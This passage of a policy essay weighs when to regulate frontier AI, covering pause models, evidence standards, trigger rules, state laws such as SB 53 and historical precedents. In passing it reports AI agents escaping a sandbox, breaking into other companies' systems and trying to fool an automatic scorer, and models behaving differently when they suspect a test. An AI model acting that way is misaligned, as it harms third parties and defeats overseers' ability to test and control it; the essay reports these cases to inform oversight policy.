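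A regulator in this scenario wants to promise that the monthly danger will stay below a ceiling. It also wants to promise that no stage of development will come more than 12 months late, so that a foreign rival doesn't take the lead. Whether it can keep both promises depends on how much protection safety research provides, which nobody knows.

Without any safety research, the final model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows, so the danger must be halved almost six times. If research is as productive as the scenario assumes, and the company devotes all its computing power to it, each halving takes 2.9 months, or about 17 months in total. The regulator has at most 30 months, the original 18 plus the permitted delay. If research is less than 57 per cent as productive as assumed, no rule can meet both the danger ceiling and the limit on delay.

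Gan also works out when a pause is most useful. The net benefit of a month's pause is roughly

m × A − w

where m is the safety knowledge gained in that month, A is the danger still ahead, and w is the danger of keeping the current model running while the company waits. At the start of the scenario, A is large and w is tiny, so a one-month pause would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75 to about 72 per cent. By month 16, the current model is so dangerous and so little development remains that an ordinary pause does more harm than good.

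A later pause can be better if stronger models make safety research much more productive and early findings lose their value. When Gan assumes that productivity triples and half the knowledge fades, the best time to begin a year-long pause moves to the ninth month, but waiting until then reduces the chance of catastrophe by only 3 percentage points more than starting at once. If safety research produces nothing, slowing down can increase the danger. In one version, limits on research computing raise the chance of catastrophe by 5 percentage points because dangerous models stay in use longer.

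"Early" here means early in those 18 months, so the result doesn't show that companies should pause in December 2026. But California spent longer than 18 months on its two bills. If anything like this scenario is possible, a legislature that wants to be able to require a pause has to create that option before the 18 months begin.

### How large is the harm, and does a reporting duty count?

These models don't provide a reliable estimate of how bad a disaster would be. Acemoglu and Lensman choose a range of one to five times an industry's output, and Gans uses a variable with no assigned value. Gan gives the probability of losing control of AI but not the monetary value of the harm. Yet the size of the harm can matter far more than the timeline. In the seven-year example, changing from the sceptic's timeline to the shorter one makes early rules four times as valuable, while raising the harm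 from 100 billion euros to 100 trillion makes them a thousand times as valuable. People who argue about dates may actually disagree about whether the worst case is a costly week-long computer outage or the deaths of millions.

The models are also mostly about how fast to develop or adopt AI, and a reporting duty need not slow down either. Gans assumes that somebody notices the harm when it appears, so his support for faster adoption is not in itself a reason to oppose such a duty. If companies can keep incidents to themselves, society suffers the harm without learning from it. Koh and Sanguanmoo's cap likewise depends on what the regulator knows, and the firm may know more.

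That makes a reporting duty look attractive under either assumption about learning, but none of the models tests one. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, for example, the same number λ determines both how soon a disaster would strike and how fast people gain confidence from its absence. The model therefore cannot represent a report that reveals a danger without bringing the disaster closer. The models also omit the harm from false alarms and the chance that a company will stop looking for problems it would have to report.

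## How much evidence should lawmakers wait for?

AI changes faster than researchers can gather evidence about its effects. The newest edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio and colleagues, attributes the evidence dilemma to this gap. A good trial takes months to run and publish, and by then companies have usually moved on to newer models. For example, a 2026 trial in which novices attempted laboratory work with AI's help used models from mid-2025.

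This delay affected the report itself. It came out in February 2026, used evidence published before December 2025, and concluded that existing systems could not yet cause a loss of control, in which AI operates outside anyone's control and there is no clear way to regain it. Five months later, OpenAI's agents escaped from a sandbox and broke into another company. OpenAI did regain control, so the conclusion still strictly holds, but a legislator who relied on it in the spring would probably not have expected what happened in July. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl had already published an early update to the first edition because, as they explained in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, the field was moving far too fast for one report a year.

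Waiting won't by itself close some of the gaps in the evidence. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap", in which a model's results in tests before release don't reliably predict how useful or risky it will be in practice. Companies also have commercial reasons to withhold important information. Lawmakers who wait will learn more only if somebody collects evidence in the meantime and shares it.

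### The argument over evidence-based policy

In September 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, Scott Wiener's first AI safety bill. He wrote that the state's approach "must be based on empirical evidence and science". Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress had told him there was little scientific evidence that advanced models would cause mass casualties.

The same year, Rishi Bommasani and 16 other researchers made a more general case in an article called *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*. They wrote that before policymakers pursue "highly committal policy", the risks should meet "a high evidentiary standard". They also proposed four steps:

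1. List the ways in which AI could do harm.
2. Study how much AI adds to each risk.
3. List the possible policies.
4. Draw up a plan that matches policies to circumstances.

Step 2 concerns what researchers call marginal risk. If a would-be poisoner can already find a recipe with a search engine, a chatbot that repeats it adds little danger, and a law aimed at the chatbot would prevent little harm.

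*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) is the best-developed reply. They agree that policy needs evidence, but argue that too high a standard can stop people from gathering it. They also find the four steps too vague to tell when each is complete. For example, a public database of AI risks that arguably satisfied the first step existed before the article came out. A legislature that promised to act after step 4 could delay indefinitely.

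They mainly argue that the existing evidence leans towards reassurance, partly because companies choose what to disclose. In February 2023 Microsoft launched Bing Chat, a chatbot that sometimes threatened its users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on its cause, so other developers could not learn from it. Companies also pay for or carry out much of the research on AI, and a study of 100 influential papers found that they mentioned performance far more often than users' rights or ethics.

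Some harms are also harder to study than others. Researchers can easily count how often a model insults a group of people, but measuring subtler prejudice in its answers is much harder. There is no data on disasters that have never happened. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine times without disaster before it exploded during its launch in 1986, and Casper and colleagues say those earlier successes contributed to engineers' neglect of safety warnings. But nine safe flights are weak evidence of safety, because even if every launch had a 10 per cent chance of disaster, the chance of nine safe flights in a row would be 0.9^9, or about 39 per cent.

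The paper's historical parallels are tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change. In each case, industries exaggerated scientific doubt to delay regulation. In 1965 a cancer doctor told the US Congress to take "no action unless it can be supported by reasonably positive evidence" about smoking. In 1990 the physicist Fred Singer called the science of global warming "too uncertain to justify drastic action at this time". Both remarks sound a lot like the letter to Newsom.

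The tobacco parallel is weaker than it looks, because the doctor was asking for evidence that already existed. The US Surgeon General had concluded in 1964 that smoking causes lung cancer. Much of the evidence about AI catastrophes does not exist yet, so someone who asks for it may be sincere. The parallels also leave out false alarms, where the people who asked for more evidence were right. The ozone layer is a better comparison, because scientists predicted the damage before anyone had detected it, which gave others a reason to look. A prediction can therefore justify funding measurements even when it is too uncertain to justify a ban.

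### Rules on what and rules on how

Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do, from process rules, which govern how they do it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule and a nutrition label is a process rule. They accept that scientific ignorance can be a good reason to delay a substantive rule, but argue that it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because those rules help reduce the ignorance.

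They list 15 such measures, including registering frontier models, writing risk assessments, letting outsiders check them, protecting whistleblowers and reporting incidents. By their count in February 2025, the European Union had fully adopted nine of the 15 and the United States only one, a government AI institute.

Written records are important here because companies have a reason not to keep them. Lawyers advise engineers not to describe a product's dangers in emails, which an opposing lawyer could show to a jury. A duty to report incidents could make the problem worse by giving companies a reason not to look for incidents. Requiring companies to carry out and document risk assessments would partly solve this, because failing to look would then be illegal. A company could still look carelessly, so Casper and colleagues want courts to be able to compare its records with those of its competitors.

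The distinction between the two kinds of rule is less clear than food labels suggest. A duty to test a model before release governs how a company works, but if the test takes six months, it also limits what the company can sell in that time. Casper and colleagues concede that their measures impose some burden and that the information they produce could lead to heavier rules. They answer that legislators would then be acting on evidence, which is what supporters of evidence-based policy want. This is a good answer as long as legislators are willing to repeal a rule when the reports are reassuring.

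### If nobody can estimate the risk

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, have a more basic objection: they think estimates of the probability of risk from artificial general intelligence are too unreliable to guide policy. Casper and colleagues quote a passage from their 2024 book *AI Snake Oil* in which they call estimating this probability "not meaningful", because nobody has past data to calibrate the predictions. They prefer measures that help under many possible futures.

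This objection weakens Bengio's appeal to a survey of AI researchers, since averaging many guesses does not produce a measurement. But a government that refuses to estimate the probability still has to decide whether to regulate. If it rejects a rule that would be worthwhile at a probability of 1 per cent, it is acting as though the probability were lower.

Measures that help in many possible futures partly avoid this problem. A hospital that fixes the security flaws in its computers is safer whether the next attacker is a criminal, a government or an AI agent. A duty to report break-ins by AI agents would have helped Hugging Face and other companies in 2026, even if no catastrophe ever occurs. But some precautions are worth taking in only one future. A long pause in development would be a waste if AI is safe, so anyone who supports only measures that help in most futures would have to reject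 a pause even if nothing else would work.

The three groups disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Bommasani and his co-authors also called for incident reporting, model testing and monitoring, although Casper and colleagues complain that the article gave regulators no particular role in these measures. The measures also fit Narayanan and Kapoor's approach because they are useful in most possible futures. None of the three groups supports heavy restrictions based on thin evidence. They differ over whether the law should compel companies to produce evidence now and whether a forecast can ever justify a costly rule.

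They are also looking at much the same facts. Bommasani, Casper and Kapoor all helped write the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and Narayanan was a senior adviser to it.

### Heavier rules need better evidence

The law already requires stronger proof when a mistake would do more harm. A judge may order someone to pay a debt if the claim is more likely true than not, but a jury must be much surer before it convicts someone of a crime. The police can open an investigation on much weaker evidence than either. Legislators could likewise impose a reporting duty on limited evidence and require much stronger evidence for a ban.

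A simple formula shows how far the standard can move. Let H be the cost of a catastrophe, r the share of the risk that a rule removes, and C the cost of the rule. The rule is worthwhile if the probability of catastrophe exceeds

p* = C / (r × H)

The table adds two rules to the earlier invented example of a catastrophe that would cost 100 billion euros.

| Rule | Cost | Share of the risk removed | Worthwhile if the probability exceeds |
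|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting | €10 million | 5% | 0.2% |
| Testing and audits | €200 million | 20% | 1% |
| Licence | €4 billion | 50% | 8% |
| Ban | €20 billion | 100% | 20% |

Suppose a legislator thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that the danger is real. She can already support the reporting duty, and testing and audits would just break even. By Bayes' rule, she should support the licence only after seeing evidence about nine times as likely if the danger is real as if it isn't. For the ban, the evidence would have to be about 25 times as likely.

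Every threshold depends on the size of the catastrophe. If it would cost 100 trillion euros, the ban becomes worthwhile at a probability of 0.02 per cent. Narayanan and Kapoor's doubts are most serious in such cases, because nobody can tell whether the true probability is 0.02 per cent or a tenth of that. The formula also assumes that a ban works and that legislators can repeal it if they were wrong.

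LeCun and Bengio have each at times proposed a single standard of evidence. LeCun wanted to see a design that could rival a cat at learning before governments regulated leading models at all. That might be a reasonable condition for a ban on superhuman AI, but it is far too demanding for a duty to report incidents. Bengio's statement that no level of catastrophic risk is acceptable errs in the opposite direction, because it would justify a ban even when the evidence supports only a duty to report.

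### How a trigger rule works

A trigger rule lets legislators agree on a response before they agree on how likely the danger is. They adopt the rule now, and its stricter duties apply only if somebody observes a stated capability or event. This saves most of the lead time, because the law and the regulator are already in place when the evidence arrives. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025, 12 AI companies published or updated safety frameworks that describe how they plan to manage risks as their models improve. Companies often make similar conditional promises in such frameworks.

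Writing a trigger rule takes four decisions. A rule about hacking might settle them as follows:

1. **The capability.** The model can take over a small company's network without human help.
2. **The test.** Testers give it a simulated network and count how often it succeeds.
3. **The safeguard.** If it succeeds too often, the developer must keep it in an isolated sandbox, monitor it constantly and offer it only to approved customers.
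4. **The decision-maker.** The developer, an outside auditor or a regulator judges whether the model has crossed the threshold.

The rule must also specify who bears the burden of proof. GPT-5.5 took over one of the British institute's simulated networks in 3 of 10 attempts, so its true success rate could be above or below half. Suppose the rule requires safeguards for models that succeed more than half the time. GPT-5.5 would need them if OpenAI had to prove that the model was below that threshold, but not if a regulator had to prove that it was above. Anthropic in effect put the burden of proof on itself when it strengthened Claude Opus 4's safeguards in 2025.

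Governments and companies are already trying similar rules. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI at first released GPT-5.6 only to selected partners because the US government had asked for time to assess the model's capabilities. Officials can make such requests quickly, but companies can't plan for them as they could for a published threshold.

According to Linford (2026), in *Anthropic slows its next AI as calls to pace AI converge*, Anthropic asked Congress to consider an initial wait of 60 to 90 days before significantly more capable frontier models help improve later ones. Lawmakers would have to define "significantly more capable", choose who measures it, and decide what must happen during the wait, since a wait without tests would produce no evidence.

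### How a trigger rule can fail

A test can miss an ability by chance. A model that succeeds in 5 per cent of its attempts has a 60 per cent chance of failing ten times in a row, but only a 0.6 per cent chance of failing 100 times in a row. Attackers can make hundreds of attempts, so a legislature that requires only ten would save little money and could miss abilities that attackers will find. Testers may also give a model worse tools or instructions than a skilled criminal would, and repeating the test does not fix that.

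Repeating a test also doesn't help if the model behaves more cautiously whenever it suspects a test, because it will still look safer than it is. Bengio and colleagues found that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in tests, so dangerous capabilities could go unnoticed before release. Models can also mistake a real setting for a test, as Claude Mythos 5 did when it took the real internet for a simulation.

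The capability may also appear before anyone tests for it. A rule requiring a test before release would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, which happened during testing. A model may cross a threshold months after it passes the test, because its developer can make it more capable by training it further or giving it more computing power for each answer.

Legislators can reduce these problems by requiring tests during training and after major changes, and by setting the threshold well below the level they fear. A lower threshold will produce more false alarms, which is tolerable if crossing it first triggers a requirement for a better sandbox, but much less so if it triggers a ban. Legislators can also add events, such as a break-in at another company, to the list of triggers. Such a break-in is hard to dismiss as a flaw in the test, but by then somebody has already suffered harm.

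### From a veto to a law

When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he asked three scholars to lead an expert report on how California should govern AI. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) set out principles but took no position on any bill. Bommasani had also co-written the article arguing that highly committal policy should require strong evidence. Bengio and Narayanan were among those who reviewed a draft of the report, though that doesn't mean they endorsed it.

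Bommasani and colleagues use "evidence" broadly, to include observed harms, forecasts, simulations, attempts to make models misbehave, and the history of other technologies. They point out that medicine can often insist on randomised trials, but the science of testing AI is too young for that. Policymakers who counted only observed harm would ignore much of what experts already know.

The report also argues that early decisions can be hard to change later, as the history of the internet shows, so waiting has consequences too. Under the approach it summarises as "trust but verify", companies should publish information about their models, outsiders should be able to test them without fear of being sued, and employees should be able to report dangers safely. A system for reporting harmful events would show what happens after release. The report calls such measures "evidence-generating policy",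 and they are much the same as the process rules that Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell want.

California followed much of this advice in SB 53 (California Legislature, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The legislature cites the expert report and says that prompt reporting will help the government respond "in the event that advanced capabilities emerge", which doesn't assume that they already have.

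### What the three state laws require

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, resembles SB 53. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, the final version dropped outside audits and whistleblower protections. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect the same day, but some of its duties begin a year later. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes it as the first state law to require independent audits of frontier developers.

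California and Illinois define a frontier model by the computing power used to train it, which is simple to check but only loosely related to how dangerous the model is. Their heavier duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

| Duty | Where it applies | Does it presuppose that current models are dangerous? |
|---|---|---|
| Publish and follow a safety framework | California; New York from 2027; Illinois from 2028 | No, only that frontier models could become dangerous |
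| Publish a report with each new model | California; New York and Illinois from 2027 | No, it mainly produces evidence |
| Report critical safety incidents | California within 15 days; New York and Illinois within 72 hours | No, it produces evidence if something goes wrong |
| Register with the state | New York and Illinois from 2027 | No, it shows officials who is building frontier models |
| Protect whistleblowers | California; Illinois from 2027 | No, it produces evidence that companies might hide |
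| Undergo a yearly independent audit | Illinois from 2028 | No, but it costs more, so it needs a more serious possibility of danger |

SB 53's safety framework comes closest to a trigger rule. A large developer must describe how it sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, how it tests for them and which safeguards it will then apply. It must follow its own framework, review it every year and publish a reason for any major change within 30 days. However, the company chooses its own thresholds, so a careless one could set them too high and still obey the law. Publication is the main protection against this, because rivals, journalists and researchers can compare the frameworks.

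The Illinois audits only partly solve this problem. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor can't have a financial interest in the developer, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor reports on whether the company has complied with the law and how good its internal controls are. The report can expose a company that ignores its own framework, but the auditor doesn't have to judge whether the thresholds were sensible.

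Illinois also forbids large developers to develop or operate a frontier model in the state unless they have filed a current disclosure statement and paid a fee. This requirement resembles a licence, but the statement covers matters such as owners and addresses, and a company can file it without proving that its model is safe.

SB 53 also covers models that a company uses only internally. Large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from such use, normally every three months. These summaries are useful because the 2026 break-ins happened before or outside any release. But they are confidential, so outside researchers can't use them as evidence.

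### The incidents that the laws may miss

SB 53 defines a critical safety incident narrowly. Three of the four kinds involve death, bodily injury or harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around its controls, but this counts only if it happens outside a test designed to bring out such behaviour and demonstrates a materially greater catastrophic risk.

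This definition probably doesn't cover the attack on Hugging Face, since nobody died and the agents were mostly trying to fool an automatic scorer, not OpenAI's staff. Anthropic's cases seem even less likely to qualify, because Claude broke into real companies without deceiving Anthropic. Illinois uses the same definition, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the same clause about deception in New York's law.

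The incidents from which the public learned most about dangerous capabilities in 2026 may therefore fall outside the duty to report. A legislature could fix this by requiring reports of any unauthorised access to another organisation's systems, whether or not it does serious damage. It could do so without assuming that models are more dangerous than it already believes. The drawback would be more paperwork, including reports of some trivial cases.

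California's lawsuit against OpenAI shows what can happen without such a duty. The state sued in November 2026 over the Hugging Face attack. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but refused to give detailed information about all the incidents it knew of. No court has yet ruled on these claims. The state could sue without a new AI law because the complaint relies on existing laws against unfair competition and nuisance. But it sued four months after the attack, and it says it still lacks the information it needs to understand what went wrong.

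New York may be able to adapt its rules more quickly. Pozza, Scott and White report in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* that the law lets a new office in the Department of Financial Services make rules. That office has already opened registration, and the state's attorney general announced on 17 November a unit to enforce the law, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). AI specialists on staff can revise a form or a reporting rule much faster than a legislature can pass a bill, though only within the powers the law gives them.

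California's law relies more on yearly reviews. From 2027, one department must recommend whether to update the definitions of frontier models and developers, and the Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymized summary of the incidents it has reviewed. Illinois will publish its first summary in 2029. Neither state's summary automatically triggers a stricter duty, however alarming it is. To impose one, legislators would have to start work on a new bill, and the lead time would begin only then.

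## What have rules made ahead of a danger cost, and what have they prevented?

LeCun's example of an absurdly early rule was regulating jet airlines in 1925. The United States began regulating aircraft the next year, when Congress passed the Air Commerce Act in May 1926. The first jet flew 13 years after the act passed, and a jet airliner first carried paying passengers 26 years after it.

The Act directed the Secretary of Commerce to register aircraft, certify that they were fit to fly, license pilots, write traffic rules and investigate crashes. It left the technical detail to officials. Their first regulations took effect on 31 December and, like the Act, did not mention jets, which nobody had built yet.

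Britain's de Havilland Comet, the first jet airliner, entered service in May 1952. Its cabin was pressurised and depressurised on each flight, and the repeated strain slowly cracked the metal. In January 1954 a Comet broke up near Elba, killing 35 people. The airline grounded the type, made dozens of modifications and resumed flights in March, before anyone knew the cause. Sixteen days later another Comet broke up near Naples, killing 21. Engineers then put a Comet's fuselage in a tank of water and repeatedly raised and lowered the pressure until it burst, after the equivalent of about 3,000 flights.

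The Comet had passed the official tests of its day. In 1956 US regulators began requiring makers of large airliners to show either that fatigue wouldn't break the structure during its working life or that the aircraft could survive the failure of one part. In 1957 they added rules for jets, including some for take-off in hot weather, when jet engines produce less thrust. The first American jet airliner, the Boeing 707, began carrying passengers in October 1958.

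LeCun is right about detailed design rules of this kind. Nobody could have written the fatigue rule in 1926, and it took two disasters to show regulators how badly the old tests worked. But by then the US already had a regulator with inspectors and the authority to set standards, so the new fatigue rule took about two years and the rules for jets were ready before the 707 was. The history therefore favours Bengio on setting up the institutions early.

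The 1926 Air Commerce Act supports Bengio's argument less than it might, because it was hardly a precaution. Aircraft were already crashing, and much of the industry wanted federal rules because it thought the public wouldn't fly without them. No one can say how many deaths the Act prevented, since engines, instruments and weather forecasts were improving at the same time.

### A drug that Frances Kelsey wouldn't approve

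Medicine offers clearer evidence that a general rule can stop a danger lawmakers never thought of. In 1937 a liquid medicine made with a poisonous solvent killed about 100 Americans. The next year Congress required companies to show the Food and Drug Administration that a new drug was safe before selling it.

In September 1960 a company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe, in the United States. Frances Kelsey, the official handling the application, found the evidence of safety inadequate and kept asking for more. She was worried at first about nerve damage. In late 1961 doctors abroad linked the drug to severe birth defects, which eventually affected around 10,000 babies worldwide. The United States had fewer than 20 known cases, mostly because Kelsey never approved the drug.

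The thalidomide case supports Bengio's answer to the aircraft objection, that a rule needn't name the exact danger. Legislators in 1938 knew nothing about thalidomide, but they had required evidence of safety and given someone the power to refuse approval. However, they knew that medicines could poison people, whereas the worst AI catastrophes have no such precedent.

The same system also shows how licensing can do harm. In 1962, partly because of thalidomide, Congress began requiring companies to prove that drugs were effective as well as safe. The economist Sam Peltzman estimated in 1973 that the change had more than halved the number of new drugs reaching Americans each year, though other researchers dispute how much of the fall the law caused. Regulators will tend to give too little weight to patients who die waiting for a good drug, because they are much harder to identify than patients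 injured by a bad one.

### Recombinant DNA

Biologists in the 1970s took precautions against a danger that nobody had seen. In July 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked colleagues to stop certain recombinant DNA experiments, which join genes from different organisms. These included putting genes from tumour viruses into bacteria, and the group wanted them stopped in case the bacteria escaped and spread disease.

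About 150 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and agreed that most recombinant DNA research could resume under precautions matched to the estimated risk. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, issued guidelines based on this principle. The guidelines set four levels of laboratory security, required weakened bacteria for riskier work and prohibited a few kinds of experiment.

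Researchers then tested whether the fear was justified by putting DNA from a mouse tumour virus into bacteria and giving the bacteria to mice in a high-security laboratory. In 1979 they reported that the bacteria were far less infectious than the virus. The NIH had already begun to loosen the guidelines, and it loosened them further in the early 1980s, until most experiments needed no special permission.

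The city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier research at Harvard for several months, and James Watson, who had signed Berg's 1974 appeal, came to regard the whole precautionary effort as a mistake. But the field kept advancing. Genentech, founded in 1976, and its academic partners produced human insulin in bacteria in 1978, and US patients could buy it in 1982.

As far as anyone knows, the guidelines prevented no epidemic, because the feared danger was small or absent. This false alarm did little harm because the rules were easy to relax. In 1977 members of Congress introduced several bills to regulate the research by statute, but none passed. If one had, scientists with reassuring results would have had to persuade Congress, instead of an NIH committee, to relax the rules.

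Precautions can also give people a false sense of security if they address the wrong danger. The organisers at Asilomar concentrated on accidents and left biological weapons off the agenda, while the Soviet Union was starting a secret programme to make such weapons with the new techniques.

### How common are false alarms?

Three stories are too few to show how often early warnings are wrong. Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner tried to find out in *The precautionary principle and false alarms* (2013), a chapter in the European Environment Agency's second volume on late lessons from early warnings. They built on an earlier study in which Hansen and colleagues searched the literature and interviewed experts, and found 88 cases that somebody had called a false alarm. They then checked whether a government had acted against the supposed danger and whether later evidence had shown that it didn't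 need to.

Only four passed:

- the US vaccination campaign against swine flu in 1976
- restrictions on the sweetener saccharin
- restrictions on irradiated food, as far as consumers' health was concerned
- action against a fungus that officials feared would ruin the US maize crop of 1971

Hansen and Tickner found that the risk was real in some of the other 84 cases. In the rest, scientists were still arguing, no government had regulated anything, or the critics had defined the risk too narrowly. Hansen and Tickner concluded that fear of false alarms is a poor reason to avoid precaution.

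Four of the 88 accusations of false alarm, or under 5 per cent, held up in the authors' judgement. Estimating how often precaution itself is mistaken would require a list of all precautionary rules, including the many that drew no complaints.

The categories also favour precaution. A case where scientists are still arguing doesn't count as a false alarm, even if decades of research have found nothing. A rule against a real risk doesn't count either, even if it costs a hundred times what it saves. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein had made a related objection to precaution in *Laws of Fear* (2005), arguing that most decisions carry risks on both sides, so being careful doesn't settle which risk to take. In the swine flu campaign, for example, the government vaccinated over 40 million people against an epidemic that never came, and the vaccine caused about one extra case of a paralysing nerve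 disease for every 100,000 people vaccinated.

The review does refute the claim that history is full of proven false alarms. It can't show that precaution usually pays.

### When avoiding a danger created it

The best-measured harm from an early restriction comes from medical advice rather than law. In 2000 the American Academy of Pediatrics advised parents not to give peanuts to children at high risk of allergies until they were three. The British government had given similar advice in 1998, and both recommendations were reasonable guesses based on little evidence.

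Researchers noticed that peanut allergy, which usually lasts for life, was about ten times as common among Jewish schoolchildren in Britain as in Israel, where babies often eat peanut snacks. In a trial published in 2015, they randomly assigned 640 high-risk infants in Britain to eat peanuts regularly or avoid them. By age five, 17.2 per cent of the children who avoided peanuts were allergic, compared with 3.2 per cent of those who ate them.

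The academy had withdrawn its advice in 2008 for lack of evidence. Nobody knows how many parents had avoided peanuts because of the advice, so the trial shows that avoidance did harm but not how much of the harm the advice caused.

If parents everywhere had followed such advice, researchers might have had no difference between Israeli and British children to study. Gans describes this problem, in which people learn about a technology's effects only by using it. It is a good argument against a worldwide ban on AI development based on thin evidence, but a weak one against a duty to report incidents.

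### Choosing models by computing power

Lawmakers who wanted to regulate frontier models before anyone had a reliable test of danger needed some way to pick them out. They chose the amount of computation used in training. A developer can estimate it before training starts, and bigger training runs have generally produced more capable models. A common approximation is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is the number of arithmetic operations, N the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model) that it uses for each token, and D the number of tokens it learns from. For example, a model with 450 billion such parameters and 27 trillion tokens takes about 7 × 10^25 operations.

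In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. His successor revoked the order in January 2025, but legislators had already copied the idea.

| Law or bill | Computing threshold | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Above 10^25, a model is presumed to pose systemic risk | The European Commission, which can also designate models below the line |
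| California's SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | Above 10^26, if training cost over $100 million | A state agency |
| California's SB 53 | Above 10^26 | The legislature |

Some people expected these thresholds to cover too many models. In *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a guide to SB 53, the law firm Orrick warned that as computing advanced, more models could cross the threshold and bring more developers under the law.

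Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that set new records, had used fewer than 10^26 operations (Radar Digital, *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, 2026). He attributed this to rapid progress in algorithms.

Outsiders had guessed wrong. In a comment on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), Vladimir Nesov wrote that he had put the initial training of the Claude Opus 4 models at about 3 × 10^26. After Kaplan's disclosure, he revised his guess to figures like those in the example above. He also noted that "most" leaves open whether Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, used more.

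### What SB 53 still covers

Kaplan's disclosure doesn't necessarily release Anthropic from SB 53. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* defines a "frontier developer" as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, at least one model using more than 10^26 operations. If Mythos or any other Anthropic model exceeded that threshold, the company still has to publish a safety framework, because it also earns more than $500 million a year.

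The gap is in the duties the law attaches to individual models. A developer must publish a report when it releases a new frontier model, and must report to the state when a critical safety incident involves one. A Claude model trained with less than 10^26 operations isn't a frontier model under the law, however capable it is. A rival that trained only such models would have no duties under the law, even if its models could hack as well as Anthropic's.

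SB 53 narrows the gap a little by counting the computation used in the original training together with that used in any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error stage in which a model learns from rewards. This means a company can't escape the definition by splitting the work into stages. But companies can also train a small model on a large one's answers, and the definition doesn't say whether the large model's computation then counts.

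Better algorithms will widen the gap. If the computation needed for a given ability falls by a factor g each year, a model that now takes C₀ operations will fall below a threshold T after

t = ln(C₀ / T) / ln(g)

years. With an invented g of 3, an ability that takes 3 × 10^26 operations today will slip below California's line in one year, and one that takes 10^27 in about two. Lowering the threshold buys time but catches weaker models as well. BackslashN pointed out that this is also bad news for proposed international agreements that would rely on monitoring large computing centres.

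### Does this prove that nobody can write the rules yet?

Experience with SB 53 supports part of the claim. Legislators had to define which systems to regulate, and within a year of the law taking effect, their definition missed many models they would presumably have wanted to include. A sceptic could fairly ask which other parts of the law will become as outdated.

The drafters knew about the weakness, though, because Anderljung and colleagues had warned of it in 2023. When Newsom vetoed SB 1047 the following year, he objected that small, specialised models might be as dangerous as the large ones it covered. He later signed SB 53, which had the same 10^26 threshold. Legislators accepted a crude measure because companies could apply it before training and outsiders might be able to check it. Their choice is little evidence about whether people can regulate a technology they don't understand.

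The error was also in the threshold, not the duties. A company can describe how it tests for dangerous capabilities, or report a break-in, no matter how much computation it used.

The more serious mistake was to make the threshold hard to change. The vetoed bill, reproduced in ETO AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, would have let a state agency set new computing thresholds. An early version of SB 53 would have let the Attorney General adjust who counted as a large developer, but the final version doesn't. The Department of Technology can only advise the legislature, according to an analysis by the California Assembly. The department must consider how simple a definition is, whether outsiders can verify it and whether a company can apply it before training. Its first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027, and it stopped accepting public comments on 1 June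 2026, six months before Kaplan published his figures.

### Would another number work better?

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested that companies pace themselves partly by pretraining loss. In pretraining, a model learns to predict text. Its loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next, so better predictions mean a lower loss. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one in eight would have a loss of ln(8), or about 2.1.

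Loss measures what the model learned instead of what the company spent, so it reflects progress in pretraining even when that progress comes from better algorithms. But Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, objects that it leaves out the effects of reinforcement learning, which comes later. For example, in his data, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's combined index of ability. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better pretraining result than its o3 but scored 137, while o3 scored 149.

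A limit on loss alone could push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks brings risks of its own. Anthropic proposes considering together what the finished model can do, how well it can evade monitoring, and how much of the work of building new AI it does, with help from outside evaluators who have access to the company. This would fit the danger better than any single number but would need far more judgement. A regulator that has to wait for a long evaluation also loses the main advantage of using computing power as the measure, which is that a company knows before it starts training whether the rule will apply.

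A sensible compromise is to use computing power only to decide which models need a closer look, and tests to decide what happens next. The threshold can then be low, because a company whose model is flagged unnecessarily only has to run tests, not get a licence. The EU's 10^25 threshold works a little like this, since a developer can argue that its model poses no systemic risk.

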